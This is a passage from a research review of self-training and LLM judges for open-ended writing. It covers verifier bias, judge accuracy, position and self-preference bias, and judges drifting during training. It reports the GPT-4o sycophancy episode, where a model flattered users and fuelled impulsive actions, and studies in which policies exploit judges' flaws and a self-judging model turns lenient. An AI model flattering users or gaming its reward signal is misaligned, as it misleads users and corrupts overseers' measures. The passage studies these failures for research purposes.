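Comments from users can also contain information a model would not find by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers with or without a user's comments. On naturally occurring examples, a large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the comments and 70 per cent without them. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. A revision counted as successful if it fixed the issue the user had raised, so models had an obvious advantage when they saw the comments.

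The benefit of outside feedback can last after the feedback stops. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a student model that learned to predict the comments of a teacher that had extra information about each task. The student later criticised and revised its own attempts without that information, and did better than a student that received comments from the teacher. A model may therefore be able to use its own feedback well if it first trains on good outside feedback.

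*Grad2Reward* (2026) is evidence against the view that the source of feedback decides whether self-generated practice helps. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions in medicine, science and other research. The model did almost as well when it acted as its own judge as when the judge was a much larger model, in one case with 30 billion parameters. This shows that a bigger judge may add little. However, larger language models may have many of the same biases as the small one, and the experiment did not compare self-judging with human ratings or real outcomes, such as what happened to patients who followed the advice.

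Feedback can also help with one task but not another. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes JETTS, a benchmark on which language-model judges were competitive at choosing among finished answers but wrote criticism that did not help models revise. A judge's high agreement with human rankings is therefore weak evidence that its comments will improve an answer.

### When the outside checker is biased

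Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own output after an outside verifier has removed the items it considers bad. They used linear regression, in which a model estimates the parameters $\theta^\star$ that connect inputs $x$ to outputs $y$. The verifier accepts an item if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c.$$

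- $\theta_c$ is the centre of the verifier's knowledge, or roughly what it takes the true parameters to be.
- $r$ sets how far an item may depart from that centre. A smaller value makes the verifier stricter.
- $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for random noise.

The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. Filtering can improve the model at first by reducing random error, though it may also introduce bias. But Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds the model converges on $\theta_c$, whatever the value of $\theta^\star$. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the value it converges on.

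Suppose condolence letters are judged only by length, the best length is 100 words, and the verifier gives its highest score to letters of 160. A model that starts at 400 words reduces its error from 300 words to 60. A model that starts at 50 words improves until it reaches 100, then gets worse until it reaches 160, where its error of 60 words is larger than the 50 it started with. Whether a biased outside judge helps therefore depends partly on how good the model already is.

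Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments with an image model and a small language model trained to summarise news. The image model started with only 500 handwritten digits, and after 40 rounds with a verifier it produced sharp, realistic ones. Without the verifier, its images degraded badly. The theory supports the sceptics' view that outside information raises the limit on a model's performance, but it also implies that the verifier's errors set a new limit.

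### Where to use human experts

If feedback must come from people, developers need to know which people to ask. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used the psychology of expertise to answer this for AI evaluation. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations. They argue that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, law and finance may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, so experts need to evaluate AI answers in those fields. Crowd workers can handle simpler jobs such as labelling images.

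Some of these choices are hard to reconcile with the research behind them. Shanteau, whom Goldfarb and colleagues also cite, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the experts who mostly perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that intelligence analysts receive on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The claim may still hold for particular tasks, since an analyst could be good at assessing a source but bad at predicting a war. Establishing that would require checking the experts' judgments against outcomes for each task.

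Goldfarb and colleagues instead measured agreement among experts. They interviewed senior practitioners about specific AI answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and had other experts apply the standards. They built an automated judge to reproduce the experts' labels. In their first application, news reporting, two experts sorted the sources cited in AI answers into six types. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

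The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to develop their own standards for sources, without the experts' labels:

| Measure of agreement with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Identifying bad sources (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
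| Scoring the sources of a whole answer (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The comparison favours the expert-guided judge because the test used the experts' own categories, which the other two judges had never seen. Some of the gap comes from knowing the standard and would exist even if the standard were arbitrary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets. In lens-model terms, the experts were consistent with one another, but the study did not measure how well their weighting of the cues matched reality.

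### Where models differ from people

Models get far more practice than people do, and can write more condolence letters in an hour than most people write in a lifetime. Developers can also return to the same prompt with the same version of the model and try a different answer, whereas a manager can't go back and hire the class of 2015 by a different method. If each answer received valid feedback, developers could see how the alternatives would have turned out, which would remove much of the problem with rejected applicants. But Maria can have a first reaction to only one of four letters, so nobody can observe how she would have reacted if she had read one of the others first.

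However, more trials may not correct the systematic mismatches that Hogarth and colleagues describe. If the judge favors polished letters, a model trained on a million of its scores would learn the same error more thoroughly than one trained on a thousand.

Training also changes the answers that the feedback has to assess. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model learned to write proposals, and a feedback model predicted how well each would work. The researchers carried out some of the proposals to check these predictions. Early in training, at step 16, a fixed feedback model was right 78 per cent of the time about whether a proposal was better or worse than others for the same problem. This fell to 52 per cent by step 64 and 43 per cent by step 128, when 55 per cent of the proposals it rewarded were worse than average. A feedback model that the researchers updated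 during training was right 62 to 68 per cent of the time at the same steps.

The policy may have found proposals that exploited the fixed model's mistakes, or it may have started producing kinds of proposals that the model could not assess.

The comparison with people is weakest for a fully closed loop, in which a model only judges its own letters and never receives a reader's reaction. Research on delayed feedback doesn't apply here, because the players in Sterman's beer game waited weeks for their deliveries but did eventually receive them. The closest human case is practice without any feedback, which helped people when they were more accurate on the answers they felt confident about.

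### Plentiful feedback that misled

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it had finished releasing three days earlier. Outside feedback had helped to make the model worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It pleased users too readily, by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

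OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release did not reveal the update's sycophancy, which none of them measured. The update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

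The ratings were fast and plentiful, and came from outside the model. Their main weakness was validity, because people can like an answer that is bad for them. They also came too early to show some of the harm. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The ratings were also ambiguous, since a thumbs-down shows that someone disliked an answer but not why.

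OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback after the release also helped the company recognise the problem within days. The expert testers were right to be uneasy, but one case is a poor reason to prefer impressions to measurements in general, especially since simple formulas often beat clinicians in Meehl's review.

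### What would settle the disagreement

The three views make different predictions about four factual questions:

- How well can models judge open-ended work? Self-training needs a judge that is right more often than not on each kind of task, not just on average.
- Does the judge remain accurate once a policy trains against it? If accuracy falls as quickly as it did for the fixed feedback model, a good score on a fixed set of answers says little about the results of training. If it holds up, the sceptics' concern about entrenchment loses much of its force.
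- Can developers build a substitute for a right answer? A list of criteria or a related task with a mechanical check might give essays and advice some of the advantages that tests give programming. The substitute would have to remain valid when a policy tries to score well on it.
- Can models learn from feedback that is late or ambiguous? Much of the outside evidence about open-ended work is of this kind, such as how a piece of advice turned out a year later. If models cannot use it, outside feedback will help least on the tasks where self-judgment is hardest to check.

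## Can models tell good open-ended work from bad?

Self-training on letters or essays requires the model's judgments to be at least partly right before training begins. Researchers test this by measuring static accuracy, which is how often a judge agrees with reference judgments on a fixed set of answers. The most relevant tests use the model's own answers, because those are what it would judge during self-training.

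### What a positive gap would permit

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model would get from filtering its answers through a judge. Their definition uses these quantities:

- $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $u(x,y)$ is the real quality of that answer, and $J(f)$ is the average real quality of the model's answers.
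- $w(x,y)$ is a weight that depends on the score from judge $g$. For example, it could be 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest.
- $f_w$ is the distribution that results from multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling.

The gap is then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

On a single prompt, the average quality after filtering is $\mathbb{E}[wu]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the original average, $\mathbb{E}[u]$, leaves

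$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The gap is therefore positive if weight and quality are positively correlated among the model's answers to each prompt, even if the judge doesn't recognise the best one.

Suppose the real quality of the four letters to Maria is 4 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D, an average of 2.75. The judge gave them 3.3, 4.7, 3.7 and 1.7. If a developer keeps the letters that scored above 3.5, B and C remain, with an average quality of 3. The gap between the kept letters and the full set is +0.25, even though the judge rejected A, the best letter. Now suppose the policy improves and stops writing one-line letters like D. The other three average 3.33, but the filter still keeps only B and C, so the gap becomes −0.33 and filtering with the same judge now lowers the average quality.

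A positive gap permits a round of improvement, provided that training reproduces the filtered answers closely enough:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible difference in average quality between the trained model's answers and the filtered answers. The guarantee covers only one round, so a developer would have to measure the gap again before the next. In experiments on school mathematics, Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. They also found that a fixed judge was less useful to stronger writers, as in the example with the letters.

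The size of the gap depended on the task. On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size tested. On small sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing, but filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from 9 to 26 per cent. All these tasks have answer keys, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Measuring the gap for condolence letters is harder because readers have to supply $u$. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish gaps in factual knowledge and computation from aesthetic gaps, and note that aesthetic work is hard to measure objectively. In their own experiments, they taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers.

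This seems to conflict with the tiny gap on trivia because the two tests differ. Davidson and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to accept or reject, whereas a filter can keep only answers the model has written. Recognising a superb letter would not help a model in self-training if it never wrote one.

### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found a way to put writing and judging on the same scale. A model answers a question several times. Its generation score, $S_{\text{gen}}$, is the quality of one of those answers picked at random. Its discrimination score, $S_{\text{disc}}$, is the quality of the answer the model picks as best. The difference is

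$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues measured a version of the generation-verification gap in which the model's chosen answer gets all the weight. They tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench, a set of varied requests. The model's choice was significantly better than a random pick in only two comparisons, both on trivia, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points.

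Only MT-Bench resembles open-ended work. GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten, with these results for four of the models:

| Model | Released | Random answer | Chosen answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2023 | 5.67 | 5.16 | −0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2023 | 6.65 | 6.48 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 2024 | 7.60 | 7.79 | +0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 version | 7.74 | 7.91 | +0.17 |

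Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at writing them. This does not show that models cannot judge. The strongest models were slightly better at choosing than at writing on nearly every task, and 160 requests may be too few to detect a small gain on MT-Bench. The researchers also deliberately sampled only highly probable answers. If those answers are similar, even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among them.

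As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the method of Yuan and colleagues sets an easier task, because the judge must rank a good answer above a bad one but need not find the best. In Maria's case, the preference pair of B over D was correct even though choosing B as the best letter was a mistake. In the experiments, models also chose better when the wrong options were more obviously wrong. But these easy comparisons become rarer as a policy improves and its drafts become more alike. Every model in this study is now more than two and a half years old.

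### Writing without obvious mistakes

A judge can score well on many tests by noticing errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do when there are no errors to notice. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in 51 categories, including poems, speeches, product reviews and eulogies.

Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automated filter removed about 15 per cent of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of answers entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the researchers found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

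The researchers tested 21 models. Fourteen were general-purpose models that received both texts and chose one. The other seven were reward models, which developers train specifically to judge. Four of these were classifiers, which read a text and output a single number, and three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Released | English | Chinese |
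|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four classifiers | 2024–25 | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 2025 | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 2025 | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 2025 | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (general-purpose) | January 2025 | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general-purpose) | 2025 | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning (general-purpose) | May 2025 | 61.0% | 56.0% |
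| OpenAI o3, high effort (general-purpose) | April 2025 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Across both languages, the classifiers averaged 52.7 per cent and the general-purpose models 53.9, where guessing would give 50. Ying and colleagues compare this with the 95 per cent that reward models reach on RewardBench, which emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. They attribute the 42-point gap to the removal of objective errors. But the two benchmarks contain different texts, so a stricter test would compare results on the same pairs before and after removing their errors. The classifiers' average may also be slightly off, because two of them have identical published English scores in seven of the eight genre groups, which looks like a copying error.

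The texts were also imperfectly matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that simply preferred longer texts might therefore have done better than chance, which makes the low scores more striking.

The paper's headline comparison of reasoning judges (81.8 per cent) with classifiers (52.7 per cent) relies on one reasoning judge in one language. The three generative reward models averaged 67 per cent in English, slightly below Doubao 1.5 Pro. Among the general-purpose models, reasoning ability had almost no relation to accuracy. The success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B still shows that a fairly small model can learn to predict these preferences well. But it is a specialised judge, and a model that starts self-training with an ordinary grading prompt may perform more like the general-purpose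 models.

Accuracy also varied by genre. OpenAI o3 agreed with the annotators on 72 per cent of pairs of English poems but only 22 per cent of pairs of scripts. Each category has only 20 to 40 pairs, so some of this variation is chance. But if a judge is wrong about most pairs of scripts, a majority vote over its repeated judgments would keep the errors they share, and training on its verdicts would make a model's scripts worse.

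### Newer judges and the order of the answers

Newer general-purpose models have not clearly done better on these pairs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave 263 of these pairs to a range of judges. Many judges have position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which answer comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge changed its verdict.

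A verdict that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half right. If $F$ is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}F + (1-F)\,a.$$

Solving for $a$ gives the last column:

| Judge | Released | Accuracy | Verdicts that flip | Accuracy of the other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | April 2025 | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
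| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Position bias is the easier kind of error to handle, because a developer can show each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that flip. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this would discard most of the data but leave verdicts that are right about 72 per cent of the time (an estimate from only about 100 pairs). But stability is a poor guide to accuracy, since Kimi K2.6's verdicts rarely flip and the stable ones are still barely better than chance.

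Swapping the order of the answers does not help when a judge rewards the wrong feature of a text. Chen and colleagues describe a chemist's question about how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. One answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software in detail, but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of ten, while the human score was 5.87. A model trained on such scores could learn to write long answers that avoid the difficult part of a question.

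### Comparing judges with expert readers

Experts also disagree about open-ended work, so a judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how often they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge compared reports from automated research projects. It agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, and the uncertainty range for the judge's figure was 54 to 80 per cent.

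*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two experts compared research questions for originality and chose the same one in 60 per cent of cases. The model agreed with one expert in 72 per cent of cases and with the other in 46 per cent. However, the experts chose the less obvious question, while the model chose the one less closely tied to its source, so some of the disagreement may come from their instructions.

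Model judges have more trouble with creative quality than with explicit requirements. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts, with one reviewer per pair. The judge and reviewers agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 63 per cent of pairs, but on which was better creative writing in only 40 per cent. Reviewers could call a tie, so random guesses would also match their verdicts less than half the time. The judge's verdicts on creative quality stayed the same in 83 per cent of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the texts, so the judge was again much more consistent than accurate.

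*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had the newest models in these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol (both 2026), choose between sections of published academic papers and versions written by models. They chose the model-written version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which judged. The researchers counted the published section as better because an expert had written it. This is reasonable on average, but readers might sometimes prefer the model's version.

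The result can reverse depending on whose preferences serve as the reference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts with examples, expert judges preferred the human versions in 82.7 per cent of cases, but lay readers preferred the models' writing. After the researchers trained models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the models' versions in 62 per cent of cases. A judge that predicts lay readers' preferences well could therefore score poorly against experts' preferences. For Maria's letter, neither group may be the right reference, because her own reaction is what matters.

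A judge's scores may not reflect everything it has learned about quality. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested Gemma 3, from 2025, and Qwen 3.5, from 2026. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models' scores agreed with expert ratings of summaries much better than crowd workers' did. On fluency, their agreement was below zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet probes, simple statistical models that read a network's internal activity, reached agreement of 0.42 to 0.60 when applied to the same judges. This supports the argument that pretrained models have unused judgment, but a self-training loop that relies on the written scores would still learn from the wrong ratings.

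### Whether the judge acquires the writer's taste

Training a model as an assistant makes its writing more predictable. If the same training also made the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge, self-training would make its writing even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for this preference in OLMo-2 (2024) and Zephyr (2023), two families of 7-billion-parameter models with published versions from successive stages of training. The version from each stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

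To measure how predictable a story is, the researchers gave it to a language model and calculated the average surprise per token:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and a lower score means a more predictable story. When scored with an untrained model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 stages scored 7 to 9 per cent lower than those from the untrained stage. For Zephyr, they scored 24 to 25 per cent lower.

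For the judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted the equation

$$p = a + b\,\Delta s + c\,\Delta \ell,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the first story, $\Delta s$ is the difference in surprise between the two stories and $\Delta \ell$ the difference in the logarithms of their lengths. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers predictable stories. When the question was which story was better, training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, on the best estimate. With only ten story prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

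Other habits changed more. A positive length effect in this table means that the judge favours longer stories:

| Measure | OLMo-2, untrained | OLMo-2, final | Zephyr, untrained | Zephyr, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length effect ($c$), asked which is "more creative" | +0.005 | +0.108 | +0.121 | +0.202 |
| Length effect ($c$), asked which is "better" | −0.069 | −0.158 | +0.071 | +0.175 |
| Average change in $p$ when the order is swapped, asked which is "more creative" | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

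Length bias grew in both model families when they were asked about creativity. When they were asked which story was better, the bias grew in Zephyr, but in OLMo-2 the preference for shorter stories grew stronger. The effect of display order grew in both families.

After training, the judges also became unreliable when asked which story was more "creative". As a basic check, the researchers paired each story with a copy with its words in random order. When asked which was more creative, the untrained judges chose the real story about nine times in ten, but every trained judge chose it less than half the time. One, an intermediate version of Zephyr, chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time. When asked which was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88 per cent of the time. Changing one word in a grading prompt could therefore ruin the training data.

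These results count against the simplest account of shared error, in which training pushes the writer towards a habit and the judge towards rewarding it at the same time. The writers changed a great deal while the judges' preference for predictable writing hardly changed, so the two roles need not change together even when the same network performs both.

Errors can become entrenched even without such a drift, because a model in training can learn to produce whatever an unchanging judge overrates. The study also followed ordinary training, in which a model does not learn from its own verdicts, and no judge read stories written by models from its own family.

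Predictability is not always a fault. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, several came out incoherent, and in six of eight blind comparisons they preferred the more predictable story. A judge with the same preference might therefore be right.

### Judges and their own writing

Many studies have found self-preference bias, in which a judge favours its own answers over those of other models. A judge that often votes for itself is not necessarily biased, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, because a strong model's answers may be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an estimate of each answer's actual quality from the judge's score.

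Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction is not enough. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and illegitimate when it is worse. But a model that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging other answers to it, and so vote for a worse answer whoever wrote it. To separate the two causes, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model:

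$$\Delta = P(\text{judge votes for its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for another model's worse answer})$$

On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6 per cent. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32.7 per cent, so only 4.9 points reflected self-preference. A 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers a lower average vote, 22.3 per cent, but 11.9 points of that reflected self-preference.

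Across the replicated experiments, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. With the control, almost none of it remained on one set of mathematics problems, but about a fifth remained on AlpacaEval. Other language models decided which open-ended answers were inferior, and most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Studies of newer judges have produced conflicting results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven rated their own selections higher than those of other models, but there was no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Showing the judges which model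 had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so it probably did not depend on their knowing which answers were their own.

A model's knowledge could produce this pattern even if the model has no bias towards its own answers. If training has taught a model that a certain treatment is best, it will tend both to recommend that treatment and to give high scores to answers that recommend it. The model may be right and the outside judges wrong. But if the treatment is a bad choice, the model's answers and scores share the error, and self-training would reinforce it.

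In self-training, the judge compares only its own drafts, so a general preference for its own writing over other models' cannot affect the result. The judge can still skew the result by overrating drafts that have its typical faults. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work that traced self-preference to a bias toward text the judge can easily predict. That bias could affect choices among a model's own drafts, even if training does not strengthen it.

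Using a different model as the judge may not remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. Models from different developers can also share preferences. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, two 2025 models from different developers, judged literature reviews. They agreed with each other more than 70 per cent of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The experts agreed with one another 86 per cent of the time about overall usefulness, so the task was not too subjective to judge. The researchers suspect that both judges gave too much weight to fluent prose and tidy formatting, and too little to whether the cited papers supported the claims.

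## Does a judge stay accurate while the model trains against it?

Static accuracy is a judge's accuracy before any policy has learned from its verdicts. Training changes the answers the judge has to compare, and if the policy and the judge are the same network, it changes the judge too. A judge that starts out accurate can therefore become inaccurate during training.

### Two ways for the score to rise

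Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes answer $y$ to a prompt, and $R_\theta(y)$ the score the judge gives that answer. In self-training both depend on the same parameters, $\theta$. The average score is

$$S = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R_\theta(y),$$

and by the product rule, a small change in the parameters affects it in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta S = \sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y).$$

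The first sum is the effect of writing more answers that already score well. Some of these answers are good, and the judge overrates others. The second sum is the effect of giving higher scores to the answers the policy already writes. This sum is zero if the judge is a separate model that stays fixed.

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good letters to Maria and 20 per cent of bad ones. A policy that writes good letters half the time has an average score of 0.55, which would rise to 0.90 if all its letters were good. Two kinds of failure would raise the average further. The policy could reach 0.95 by writing only a kind of bad letter that the judge passes 95 per cent of the time, and the average would reach 1.00 if the judge passed everything, even with no change in the letters.

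A judge that compares letters two at a time cannot approve every letter, because one in each pair has to lose. This removes the direct reward for leniency, but the policy can still produce letters that the judge overrates.

### A fixed judge and a changing policy

Raychev and colleagues studied how policies that write short stories respond to fixed, separate judges. To measure story quality many thousands of times, they trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters. Its training data were 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more of readers' votes marked as better. On pairs it had not seen, it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time.

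The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the reference judge's verdicts. Each small judge compared pairs of stories that a policy had just written, and the policy learned from these verdicts through DPO. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's latest stories for the reference judge to rate.

Some of the small judges named the better story immediately (answer-only judges), while others wrote out their reasoning first (reasoning judges). At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet when each policy was compared at its best point, training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

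The researchers expressed the reference judge's verdicts as Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use for players. A policy rated $d$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

The policies trained with answer-only judges peaked 126 points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the results depended on the size of the policy:

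| Policy size (parameters) | Advantage of the answer-only judge at the peak | When the policy with the reasoning judge peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 points | Near the end (about step 460) |
| 1.7 billion | +113 points | Near the end |
| 4 billion | +135 points | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | +302 points | About step 130 |

With the reasoning judge, larger policies began to decline sooner. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though they did not test this.

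The 4-billion-parameter policy shows the first kind of failure. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The 302-point fall means that the reference judge would pick the earlier version's stories over the later version's about 85 per cent of the time.

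Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. The researchers saved copies of one reasoning judge as its static accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 per cent. Training against the copy with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than training against the final copy.

### Why a more accurate judge can teach worse

Static accuracy counts a judge's mistakes, but their effect on training depends on which pairs they concern. For one pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how far training has moved the policy towards the better story and away from the worse one, measured as the difference between their log-ratios. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it labels the pair wrongly. Raychev and colleagues show that a mistake changes the gradient of the loss by

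$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

This quantity depends on how the two stories differ, so mistakes about a single feature, such as an opening quotation, all push the policy in the same direction.

The static test also used human-written stories, but in training the judges compared stories written by the policy. The researchers had rewarded the reasoning judges for correct verdicts without checking the reasoning. They suspect that these judges learned arguments that led to correct verdicts on human-written stories but not on the policy's.

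The experiment does not show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO. The reference judge was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges.

No people rated the policies' stories. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the policies' peaks in two of the settings. It chose the policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other), which they call inconclusive. The reference judge's ratings would predict wins of about 68 and 82 per cent, both above the uncertainty ranges for the larger model's results. The larger model's comparisons therefore show a smaller advantage than the reference judge's ratings do, or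 none.

In the setting with 17 wins, 94 per cent of the answer-only policy's stories shared an opening line. Those stories also repeated more lines than the ones from the policy with the reasoning judge.

Larger judges did help. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge and at 1,488 with an answer-only judge of its own size. A model that judges itself cannot use a larger judge.

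### A judge that becomes lenient

Dash and colleagues tested what happens when the policy and the judge share parameters and training optimises both for the judge's approval. Each prompt made explicit demands, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word, and came with a checklist of yes-or-no questions written by another model. The model being trained, Command R7B, answered each prompt, then answered the checklist questions about its own response. Its reward depended on how many requirements it judged satisfied.

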